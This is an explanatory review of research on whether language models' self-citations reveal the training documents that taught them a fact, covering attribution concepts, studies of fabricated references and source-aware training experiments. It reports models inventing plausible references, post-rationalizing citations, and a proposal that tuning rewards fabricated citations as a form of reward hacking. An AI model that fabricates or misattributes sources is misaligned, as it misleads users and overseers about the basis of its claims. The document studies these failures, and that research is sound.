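# Whether a language model's self-citation reveals the causal origin of its knowledge

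## What does it mean to ask where a model's knowledge came from?

A self-citation is a source that a language model names from its trained weights alone, with no document retrieved or supplied when it answers. For example, a chatbot with web search switched off might give the depth of a lake and, when asked for a source, the title of a survey. The survey may well exist and contain the figure, but that doesn't show that the model learned the figure from it, since the model could have learned the figure and the title separately during training.

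### From documents to weights

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it uses to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The finished model has no copy of the documents to look things up in. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without any source text supplied.

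Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering questions from a model's parameters alone to taking a closed-book exam. They gave the model T5 only the question, and their best version scored 61.6% on a set of quiz-league questions, competitive with systems that searched for the answer. They also noted that a system that looks things up usually gives some indication of what it consulted, whereas theirs spread its knowledge across its parameters "in an inexplicable way".

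It is hard to check whether this knowledge depends on the training documents for most commercial models, because the companies do not release the data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) checked it in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models whose whole corpus of 97 million web documents is public. They searched the corpus for the answers to two standard sets of questions, then asked a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters the same questions. The model got about 20% right on one set and 11% on the other when they had found the answer in the corpus, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% when they had not. The larger models in the family were also more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty of the documents they had verified as when it appeared in one to five. So the corpus matters a great deal, but when a fact appears in fifty documents, any of them could be the origin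 of the model's knowledge, and counting them does not identify which.

Real training sets are far larger. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on about 3.1 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in pretraining, 81 million documents in a middle stage, and 1.7 million in the final stages that turn the model into an assistant. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

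Two of the later kinds of training matter for citations. In continued pretraining, developers train an existing model further on next-token prediction, often using a small, carefully chosen collection of text, which can add new facts. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) used both in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They continued pretraining on documents that each carried an identifier (a title or code by which the model can name the document), then used instruction tuning to get the model to give the fact and the identifier together. They hold that the tuning stage only elicits what the model has already memorised. In general, though, a model can learn a fact at one stage and a source name to go with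 it at another.

### Retrieved pages and self-citations

Most citation systems search the web or a database rather than relying on the model's weights. They put the passages they find into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with markers that point to those passages. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these external citations, and call those that come from the weights internal citations. An external citation at least points to a page that exists and that the model had as input.

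A correct citation does not show that the model used the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. If the model answered from parametric knowledge and then attached a retrieved page that happened to agree, the citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the page. They call this post-rationalization. To test for it, they took short phrases from a model's own cited answers, inserted them into other retrieved passages that the model had not cited, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, with a control run that left out the planted words,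 and got lower rates: 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These percentages measure how easily planted words move a citation to another passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They do show that a model can have the right page in its prompt and still cite another for superficial reasons.

When a model cites a retrieved page, an experimenter can test the citation by altering the page and rerunning the model, which takes seconds. The corresponding test for a self-citation is to remove the document from the training data and retrain the model. This difference is the main practical reason there is so much more evidence about retrieved pages than about parametric knowledge, and why people so often check whether the cited document contains the claim instead.

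### Three relations between a claim and a document

A document supports a claim if its text states or entails that claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls identifying such documents corroborative attribution, and points out that it does not depend on the model. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it, including documents that were in neither model's training data.

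A document can also influence the model to make the claim. It has this influence if training the model on the same data without it would change how likely the model is to give the answer. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution. What should count as a change is partly a matter of choice. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Under a definition based on meaning, a document contributed to this answer if the model trained without it would say "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would say "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length. Under a definition based on probabilities, both cases could count as changes. The causal origin of a piece of knowledge is the document or set of documents whose presence in training produced it.

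Self-citation also involves a relation between the claim and a name. The model may associate a document's title with the claim and give that title when a user asks for a source. It may have learned this association separately from the claim, either from different text or at a different time.

A model can correctly cite a document it was never trained on, as in this invented example. Document A, the *Varrow Basin Survey*, records that Lake Varrow is 214 metres deep. Document B, a page from a hiking guide, contains the sentence "For the depth of Lake Varrow, see the *Varrow Basin Survey*" but gives no figure. Document C, an entry in the *Halden Gazetteer*, gives the depth as 214 metres and does not mention the survey. Developers train a model on B and C but not A. When a user asks how deep the lake is and where the figure comes from, the model answers 214 metres and cites the *Varrow Basin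 Survey*.

| Document | Supports the depth? | Influenced the answer "214 metres"? | Does the model cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the survey | Yes | No, it was not in the training data | Yes |
| B, the hiking guide | No | Little or not at all; it supplied the citation | No |
| C, the gazetteer | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a model learned a figure from a gazetteer but cites a survey that was not in its training data. The citation passes the usual test, because a user who opens the survey will find the figure there. The gazetteer's figure may even have come from the survey, in which case the survey is where people got it. But the survey is still not the causal origin of the model's knowledge, which depends on what the model was trained on.

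Small changes to the example show that each relation can hold alone. If the model is trained only on C, the survey still supports the depth, but it played no part in the answer and the model has no title to give. Suppose instead that C also gives the lake's length, 9 kilometres, and the model confuses the two numbers and answers that the lake is 9 metres deep. C influenced that answer without supporting it, and the model does not name C. *ContextCite* (2024) makes a similar point about documents in the prompt: when a model misinterprets a passage, a search for causes would find that passage even though a search for supporting text might find nothing. Finally, suppose the hiking guide's author carelessly cited a survey that measured only the lake's area. The model would still cite the survey for the depth, and its learned association would be the only connection between them.

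A hiking guide would more likely include the number as well: "According to the *Varrow Basin Survey*, the lake is 214 metres deep." A model could learn both the fact and the survey's name from that sentence, again without the survey itself being in the training data. Such text is common in encyclopedias, news reports and the reference sections of papers.

Finding the model's exact words in a training document does not establish where its knowledge came from either. OLMoTrace searches a model's full training data for word-for-word matches with its output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as support for it.

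### Two hypotheses about self-citation

Two hypotheses could explain how training leads a model to cite a particular source for a fact in its parametric knowledge. They differ over which documents matter. The origin hypothesis is that the citation depends on the document from which the model learned the fact, while the pairing hypothesis is that it depends on whatever text paired the source's name with the fact.

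The origin hypothesis predicts that the model trained on B and C will name the *Halden Gazetteer*, provided it has learned that title, while the pairing hypothesis predicts that it will name the survey. Retraining the model without the hiking guide would make the difference clearer. If the pairing hypothesis is right, the retrained model should still give the depth but stop citing the survey for it. If the origin hypothesis is right, removing the guide should not change the citation, because the model did not learn the depth from the guide.

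The two predictions coincide in much of the training data. A document that states a fact under its own title both teaches the model the fact and pairs the fact with the title, so a correct citation does not show which of these led to it. Khalifa and colleagues define their task as citing the documents from which the model acquired its knowledge, but they score a citation by whether it matches the gold document, the one counted as correct because it supports the answer. They designed their corpus with exactly one document per fact, so the same document supports the answer, is the origin of the fact, and carries the identifier. Huang and colleagues hope that internal citation may help trace outputs back to training data, but they count a citation as correct if the document entails the claim or, for short answers, matches the gold document. A high score on either test is therefore compatible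 with both hypotheses.

One detail in Khalifa and colleagues' account bears on the choice between the two hypotheses. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. Unless they prevent it, the model can then draw on earlier documents in the sequence while it learns to predict a later document's identifier. This badly hurt citation in initial experiments, so Khalifa and colleagues blocked it. They think the model had linked the identifier with knowledge from neighbouring documents. If they are right, the model associated the identifier with facts that merely appeared near it, as we would expect under the pairing hypothesis. This evidence deserves only modest weight, because they were describing a problem they had fixed, not testing the two hypotheses.

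The answer may also vary from claim to claim. A model could cite a paper because it learned a result there, if the result appears in that single titled paper, but cite a famous book for another fact because thousands of pages attribute the fact to that book.

### Reliability and access

One might judge a self-citation by two standards. The first is reliability, which means that the document the model names is usually the causal origin of the fact. The second is access, which means that the model contains information about which document it learned the fact from, and that the citation depends on that information.

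A model can reliably cite the causal origin of its knowledge without having access to that origin. Suppose 95 of every 100 facts in a corpus appear only once, each in a document headed by its own title. A model that perfectly learned which title goes with each of those facts would name the causal origin at least 95 times in 100, even if it learned nothing about origins. A user could reasonably rely on its citations for that corpus. The other five facts might resemble the depth of Lake Varrow, and the model could cite the wrong document for them with no outward sign of error. The success rate also depends on how the documents were laid out, so it would not carry over to a corpus in which most facts circulate in copies and second-hand reports.

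A test of access therefore has to change the origin while keeping the pairings the same. Suppose developers train two models on the hiking guide. One learns the depth from the gazetteer and the other from a newspaper article, and the two models have equal opportunity to learn both sources' names from other text. If both models cite the survey, the citation gives no information about where either got the figure. If each cites the source it learned from, the pairings can't account for the difference, and access is the better explanation.

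*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's report of whether it had used a document supplied in the prompt depends on internal state left over from answering the question. A training document leaves changes to the weights, mixed with the changes from every other training document, but no such state for the model to consult.

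## How does a model produce a reference with nothing to look up?

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. It has no catalogue of publications to check the reference against. Researchers call a reference fabricated, or hallucinated, when no such work exists. Neither word implies an intention to deceive, and the closest human parallel is probably confabulation, in which a person sincerely fills a memory gap with something false.

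### One token at a time

Suppose a user asks for a paper on a marketing method, with the authors, year, title and journal in that order. The model assigns a probability to each possible first token, and tokens that begin a surname get high probabilities because bibliography entries in the training data usually start with surnames. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces the authors' names, a year, title words that suit the topic, a journal in which such a title could appear, and a volume number that roughly fits the year. Each choice depends on all the text before it, so the parts tend to suit one another.

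The probability of the whole reference is the product of these steps. If $q$ is the user's request and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the reference, then

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q) = P(t_1 \mid q)\, P(t_2 \mid q, t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}).$$

No term in this product depends directly on whether the complete reference exists. Existence matters only through training. If a real reference appeared many times in the training data, each of its tokens will have become very likely after the ones before it. Otherwise, the model must rely mostly on general patterns. Suppose a field has 20 teams of authors, 50 typical titles and 10 journals, and has published 200 papers. The teams, titles and journals can be combined in 10,000 ways, so only 2% of the combinations are real. A model that had learned the parts but not which ones belong together would write references that look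 normal but almost never exist.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) reports a case in which GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on a way of ranking customers by their purchases. It cited a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The article does not exist, but Niimi found likely origins for several of its parts. Two of the four surnames appear on a 2007 paper about product preferences, the title opens like that of a 2005 paper by other people, and the journal is real.

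A model can reproduce a reference exactly by predicting likely text, without treating citations specially. When a string is common enough in the training data, the most likely next token is the correct one at every step. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, suggested instead that ChatGPT may try to recognise citations and copy them. They argued roughly that a model that only predicted likely text would hardly ever get a reference exactly right.

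### Learning a reference from the papers that cite it

A paper usually prints its title and full list of authors once, on its first page, but a famous paper also appears in the reference lists of thousands of other papers, and in lecture notes and blog posts. So most of the text a model could learn the reference from was written by people citing the paper. The model could learn the reference perfectly even if the paper itself was behind a paywall and never entered the training data. The citing sentence often states the paper's finding too, so the model could learn both from it, just as a reader could learn the survey's figure for Lake Varrow from the hiking guide that quotes it.

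Niimi's study compares how well GPT-4.1 recalls a reference with how often other works cite it. Niimi chose twenty topics in computer science and asked the model for five recent papers on each, with no access to search. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. For the references that matched real papers, Niimi looked up each paper's citation count on Google Scholar and used a language model's numerical representations of text to score how similar the generated reference was to the true one, with 1 as a near-perfect match. Similarity rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), so each doubling in citations went with roughly the same gain in similarity.

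Niimi also reports that the model begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them near 90 citations, and that it reproduces them almost word for word beyond about 1,200. The evidence for sharp thresholds is weaker than the evidence for the overall trend. The figure of 90 is the midpoint of a gentle fitted curve. By the curve's published coefficients, similarity rises from a quarter to three quarters of its range between about 11 and 740 citations. The figure of 1,200 comes from the least-cited paper in the group that the model recalled almost perfectly, which doesn't mean that it recalls every paper above that level. Niimi's examples of errors include papers with about 2,600, 3,100, 12,200 and 19,600 citations. In the last example, the model seems to have combined two similarly titled papers by the same lead author with a survey-style title.

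The sample is also limited because GPT-4.1 chose the papers. A little-cited paper could enter the study only if the model named it, so the results do not measure how likely the model is to recall little-cited papers in general.

We would expect a correlation with citation count if models learn references from citing text, but the correlation doesn't prove that they do, because highly cited papers also tend to have more copies online and more discussion of their contents. The pattern of errors within each reference is more specific evidence. Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, while full lists of co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. This gap would be a little surprising if the model had learned mainly from the papers themselves, since a paper's first page lists all the authors together.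 Other writers often name only the first author, followed by "et al.", and leave the journal to the reference list. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Niimi counted the co-authors as correct only if all the names the model gave were right, and a long list offers more chances for a mistake.

The publication year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi attributes this to the model guessing a year from when the topic was most active. But the prompt may be part of the cause. It asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the year, and the four wrong references that Niimi shows beside their correct versions are all dated 2023.

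### Fabrication rates in 2023

Researchers began counting fabricated references soon after ChatGPT's release. Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, then searched for every work in the bibliographies. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) put 160 questions from agricultural scientists and crop growers to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and asked for supporting evidence. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave three chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews of shoulder treatments and asked them to find suitable trials.

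| Study | Model | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% |
| Zuccon and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 450 | 86% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 139 | 40% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | 119 | 29% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Bard (Google) | 104 | 91% |

GPT-3.5 appears in all three studies, with rates from 40% to 86%, so the rate depends on the task as much as the model. The studies also used different definitions. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real if its title and authors at least nearly matched, even when the journal was wrong. Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong, which could include a garbled reference to a real paper.

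The fabricated references were consistent with a process that makes each part plausible in turn. Only 2% of the fabricated articles in Walters and Wilder's sample named a journal that doesn't exist. Zuccon and colleagues often found that the journal, volume and issue were real and matched the year, and that the page numbers fell within that issue but didn't match those of any article in it. Many of the listed authors were real researchers, though some worked in medicine, not agriculture.

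Zuccon and colleagues also checked the content of 50 references that existed. Five fully supported ChatGPT's claims, six partly supported them, and 39 did not support them. Most of the existing references were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the topic, so a model can name a real page without remembering anything about it. ChatGPT also cited a real journal article on how phosphorus affects carbon in soil. The agricultural scientist on the team judged the article very good evidence for the question, but ChatGPT's answer was wrong and did not discuss phosphorus.

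### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on average, but the improvement is uneven. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without web search. Across all the models, 55% of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026.

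The test was demanding because in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team removed was itself a published fabrication, so the model had no real original to recall. Any real paper with a working identifier would still have counted as verifiable. The models rarely repeated the published fabrications, which suggests that they were making up new references rather than remembering false ones, though some of the passages with fabricated references may have appeared too late to be in their training data.

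Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10%, but it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. When it did answer, 21% of its references were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely declined, and 78% of its responses named a real paper with a working identifier. Only 55% were right in every detail that Topaz and colleagues checked, though this was still the best result of any model. The usual mistake in references to real papers was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which fits Niimi's finding. The year and journal were right in over 95% of these references. The two studies are hard to compare on this point because Niimi examined errors in each field only for references that were partly wrong, whereas Topaz and colleagues examined them for references with the right title and an identifier that was right.

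Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, got better results on a more forgiving task. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, venue and abstract of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without retrieval. They ran the model once with low reasoning effort and once with high, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. At the low setting, 78.3% of the references closely matched a real record, 12.4% matched no record well enough, and the rest were possible matches. At the high setting, 84.8% closely matched and 6.8% did not match well enough.

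A reference that matches no record may still be real, since databases have gaps. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes that a real reference can also fail a check because it gives a preprint while the database lists the published version. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, a study of four other models, examined 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not determine the status of the other 15.

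GPT-5.5 had nothing to look up at either setting, so the longer reasoning must have made better use of what was already in the weights, perhaps by dropping doubtful candidates. But the evidence for that explanation is weak. Summaries of the model's reasoning mentioned checking authors and titles far more often at the high setting, yet within each setting Mobini and colleagues found no consistent rise in verified references when the summaries described more checking.

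Models fabricate more references on less familiar subjects. Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three psychiatric disorders in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder. We would expect roughly this pattern if a model recalls common references and constructs rare ones.

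Missing knowledge may not fully explain fake references, because a model that can't recall a reference could decline to give one. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared successive open models without internet access and found that those from 2026 gave far more references than those from 2025, and more fake ones in total. The fake share rose from 10% to 20% between two DeepSeek models and from 5% to 14% between two Kimi models, but stayed flat for one pair of Qwen models and fell for another. The proposed explanation, which the comparison did not test, is that developers now reward models for citing pages they find with search tools, and that the models keep citing without those tools.

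*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that tuning can also encourage fabrication. Developers often tune models towards responses that human or automated judges prefer, and a judge who does not check references will like a fabricated one as much as a real one. The study compares versions of the same model from before and after each stage of tuning, and includes unanswerable questions, for which any citation must be fabricated. If fabrication came only from missing knowledge, it should depend only on how hard a reference is to produce. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 already suggests that how readily a model cites is partly separate from how much it can recall.

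### Asking who wrote it

If a model constructs a reference from general patterns, it should have no stable memory of the work's other details. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test that needs no outside database. They compare the test to interviewing witnesses separately and asking open questions.

They first asked each of six models for 1,000 titles, five on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a web search for the exact words returned any results, and four computer scientists who checked a sample of 100 agreed with at least 99% of these labels. The share of invented titles ranged from 47% for GPT-4 to 77% for a mid-sized Llama 2 model. For each title, they then asked the same model who the authors were, three times in separate sessions. They had the model estimate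 how much the lists overlapped, and averaged the results into a score. For one title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the lists had no names in common, which they took as a sign that the model had invented it.

The test worked fairly well on the stronger models. With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the work existed did just as well. Asking for the authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method was effective on the weaker models. Agrawal and colleagues took the results as a sign that the models contain information they don't use when they first write a reference, and that better methods of generating text could reduce fabrication without new training.

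The test can accept invented references and reject real ones. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then named the same two authors all three times, because the title resembled that of their famous textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*. If a model has learned a real title but not who wrote it, its answers vary and the test wrongly flags the work as invented.

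The more important limit for the question of causal origin is that the test doesn't involve the claim the model cited the work for. An experimenter could run it on a bare list of titles and get the same scores. It measures whether the model consistently links a title to the same authors, which a model can easily do for a real work even if it learned nothing from it. If the hiking guide had also named the survey's authors, the model in the Lake Varrow example could name them every time, even though it learned the depth from the gazetteer. Agrawal and colleagues reason that consistent answers suggest the reference was in the model's training data. That seems right, but a model can be trained on a reference to a work without learning the cited fact from that work. Asking about the work's contents would be a harder test, though a model could pass that too if its training data included reviews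 or summaries.

### What fabricated references imply about real ones

Models can produce a complete, fluent reference to a document that does not exist. Such a reference cannot name the source of the model's knowledge, so it rules out the simplest origin hypothesis, that a model always cites by tracing a fact back to the document that taught it. It is also a problem for the simplest pairing hypothesis, since usually no training text will have paired the invented title with the fact. Both hypotheses need to allow for a model that falls back on the general patterns of bibliographies.

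Some real citations are more closely tied to their sources than others. When GPT-4.1 reproduces a famous paper's twelve authors in order, it is relying on training text about that particular paper, not only on what references in the field tend to look like. The same token-by-token process can also produce a real reference from almost no specific memory. In either case, what links the reference to the claim it accompanies is an open question. If 85% of a model's references match real works, the model might have learned the accompanying claims from nearly all of those works or from hardly any of them, and we could not tell which from a lower fabrication rate.

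To find out, researchers need to know and control which documents the model trained on. None of these studies of commercial chatbots could do that. Some researchers have done it by training smaller models to cite a known set of documents, and Huang and colleagues found that such models cited more reliably than GPT-4.1.

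## What does a model learn when it is trained to cite its pretraining documents?

Khalifa and colleagues continue pretraining a model on documents with identifiers and then instruction-tune it, a method they call source-aware training. A model trained this way could learn where its knowledge came from, or only that a particular identifier tends to follow a particular fact.

### One document for each fact

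The corpus for this experiment, BioCite, consists of 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each person has up to six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program built each document by choosing two to four people and some facts about each, and it used every fact only once. For example, one document gives Lora Johnston's birth date and her employer, Microsoft Teams, along with facts about three people named Austin, Brown and Goodwin. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, combines the first three letters of each person's last name in random order. If a user asks where Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give that identifier.

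Khalifa and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on all the documents. They then instruction-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on questions about the other half, so the model had seen the test documents' identifiers only in the documents themselves. They let it cite only identifiers that exist in the corpus, so it could not fabricate one. Their main citation score, Hits@1, is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model ranked the gold document's identifier first.

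With a name as the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the gold document for 47.3% of those (Hits@1). With random eight-digit identifiers, which give no clue to a document's contents, it answered 95.9% correctly, but Hits@1 fell to 39.8%. The model gave both the right answer and the right identifier for about 42% of all questions with names and 38% with digits, so the clues in the names helped less than the Hits@1 scores suggest.

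Both rates are far above chance, since there are 100,000 identifiers to choose from. But the model named the wrong document for more than half of the facts it had learned, even though each fact could have come from only one document in the corpus.

Khalifa and colleagues checked whether the model was just matching last names to identifiers. They compared the model's ten highest-ranked identifiers across 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same last name. The average overlap was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists, so last names alone can't explain the results. The model might still have learned which documents mention Lora Johnston without learning which one gives her employer. If the corpus contained all six facts about her, we would expect them to be spread over four or five documents, and a random choice among those would be correct about a quarter of the time. The model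 did better than that, so it probably learned some links between identifiers and individual facts.

### Where the identifier goes

Of the three positions for the identifier, only the one after every sentence worked well, and it made the training text about 80% longer. When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of each document, the model cited poorly on the test documents. Placing it at the beginning also made the answers worse, perhaps because the model had learned to state facts after an identifier.

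Khalifa and colleagues think the single identifiers failed because the training didn't match the test. When the identifier appears only at the end of a document, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, including the facts about Austin, Brown and Goodwin. In the test, it has to predict the identifier from only a question and an answer about Johnston's job. When the identifier follows every sentence, the model is trained to predict bro-goo-aus-joh immediately after the sentence about her job, which is much closer to the test.

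They did get the end position to work by teaching the model, during instruction tuning, to follow its answer with the rest of the document before giving the identifier. In the Johnston example, it would write "Microsoft Teams", then the remaining two sentences, which are about Kyle Goodwin, and then the identifier. The model could then cite test documents reasonably well.

These results count against the origin hypothesis, at least for this model. The model learned where Johnston works from the same document in every version, and the identifier is always attached to that document. If the model could trace a fact back to the document it came from, the position of the identifier should matter much less. The model with the identifier at the end had also learned it, because the same pretraining was enough for it to produce the identifier once it recited the end of the document. The model seems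 to have learned the identifier as something that follows certain text, and it needed that text to produce it.

### Copying a fact and reshuffling a document

Models often need to see a fact several times, in different forms or positions, before they can answer questions about it, so Khalifa and colleagues normally trained on three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. They also tried copying the facts from each document into other, randomly chosen documents. Copying improved the model's answers but not its citations, whereas reshuffling improved its citations.

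Suppose each method gives the model three copies of the sentence about Johnston's job. Reshuffling puts the same identifier after all three copies, while copying puts a different identifier after each. The model gets the same amount of practice with the fact either way, but only reshuffling gives it more practice pairing that fact with bro-goo-aus-joh. Under the pairing hypothesis, that extra practice should improve citation.

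This comparison is not fully decisive. Once three documents contain the fact, the model may have learned it from all three, and it is unclear how to divide the credit. If only the original document counted as gold, a model that cited one of the copies would have been marked wrong, even though the copy contained the fact and carried the identifier the model cited. The flat citation score could therefore hide some learning. Still, the model became better at answering without becoming better at naming the gold document, so the two abilities depend on different kinds of repetition.

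### Passive and active indexing

Every sentence in BioCite follows one of six templates. Real documents are longer and state facts in many ways. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether models could learn to cite those too. Their corpus contained about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of invented articles written after the models' original training data ended.

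The researchers identified documents by their titles. In an early test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the correct title first for 53.3% of scientific papers, compared with 2.0% when the identifiers were number codes based on groups of similar documents. Some web pages had no usable title and many RepliQA articles shared titles, so a language model wrote new ones for them.

Passive indexing, the simpler of their two main training methods, adds the document's title to the end of each chunk. Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that use the titles. Some questions name a document and ask about something in it, which trains the model to go from a source to a fact. For the other direction, a language model reads passages from two to four documents and writes an instruction and a long answer, with a title after each claim. The synthetic text came to 2.75 billion tokens,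 about seven times the size of the original corpus.

Huang and colleagues then instruction-tuned each model and tested it on four tasks. ASQA has factual questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and ELI5 has open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, with web pages as supporting documents. SciQAG has short questions about a single scientific paper, and RepliQA has short questions about a single invented article. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that counted as correct, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5.

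| Task | A citation is correct if | Instruction tuning only | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | the document entails the claim | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| ELI5 | the document entails the claim | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| SciQAG | it names the gold document | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| RepliQA | it names the gold document | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Passive indexing almost completely failed on SciQAG and RepliQA, the two tasks with gold documents. Putting the title after every sentence had worked on BioCite but reached only 2.5% on each of these tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to BioCite's rigid structure. Active indexing did far better, and Llama-3.1-8B did better still, reaching 39.3% on SciQAG and 36.2% on RepliQA, but even these models named the wrong document most of the time.

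GPT-4.1 gave much better answers than the trained Qwen models, but its citation precision was 23.0% on ASQA and zero on ELI5 and SciQAG. The comparison is rather unfair to GPT-4.1 because it had not been trained on this set of titles, some of which a language model had made up for the experiment. The researchers also could not restrict it to titles in the corpus, as they did with their own models.

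A judge model rated the accuracy of the SciQAG answers at 65.9 out of 100 for the Qwen model that had skipped continued pretraining, 65.7 after passive indexing and 66.6 after active indexing. On average, then, the model could answer about as well without further training on the papers. It may have learned much of the science in its original training, whether from these papers, other papers or textbooks, and only later learned, as a separate association, which title to give with it. The averages can't show this for any particular answer, since the model could have learned some answers from the papers during the further training while forgetting others.

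### Right source, wrong answer

Huang and colleagues found several cases in which a model could cite the right document even when it did not know the answer. We would expect a model to have trouble doing this if it cited documents by recalling where it learned the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with Wikipedia articles as sources, their one-billion-parameter model answered 34.7% of the questions correctly but had a citation precision of 59.6%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two steps of reasoning, it answered 26.0% correctly and had a citation precision of 55.9%.

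These scores come from a model tuned on the tasks but not trained on documents with identifiers. Adding passive indexing on Wikipedia made little difference, probably because the model already knew many Wikipedia titles or could guess them from the topic. When asked who composed *The Planets*, a model can correctly cite the article "The Planets" even if it names the wrong composer.

This also affects how we should read the ASQA results, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already had a citation precision of 20.0% before indexing and reached only 30.9% with active indexing. RepliQA is a cleaner test because its invented articles were not in the original training data. Even there, Huang and colleagues found that their best 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on RepliQA gave the right citation but a wrong answer in 6.2% of cases. In another 7%, the cited document supported the answer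 but was not the gold document.

Two of their examples show what they call a title lure, where a document's title misleads the model. In one, they asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, and the model cited an article called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title fits the topic, but the article does not support the answer. The gold document was a different article about Boston's infrastructure.

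In the other example, they asked the model for the date of the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season. It gave the right date, 19 May 2023, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the RepliQA article on intramural sports in the city. Unless the model guessed, it must have learned the date from the RepliQA article or from synthetic text based on it. The cited article was neither evidence for the answer nor its causal origin.

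They also tested how well models could name the gold document when given different amounts of text. With active indexing on RepliQA, the model ranked the right title first 95.2% of the time when it had the full document, 66.4% when it had the question and the correct answer, and 54.2% when it had the question and its own answer. In the second case the experimenters supplied the answer, so the model could name a source for a claim whether or not it would have made the claim itself. This suggests that it predicts the title from the words of the question and answer. We would expect it to do worse with its own answers because many were wrong.

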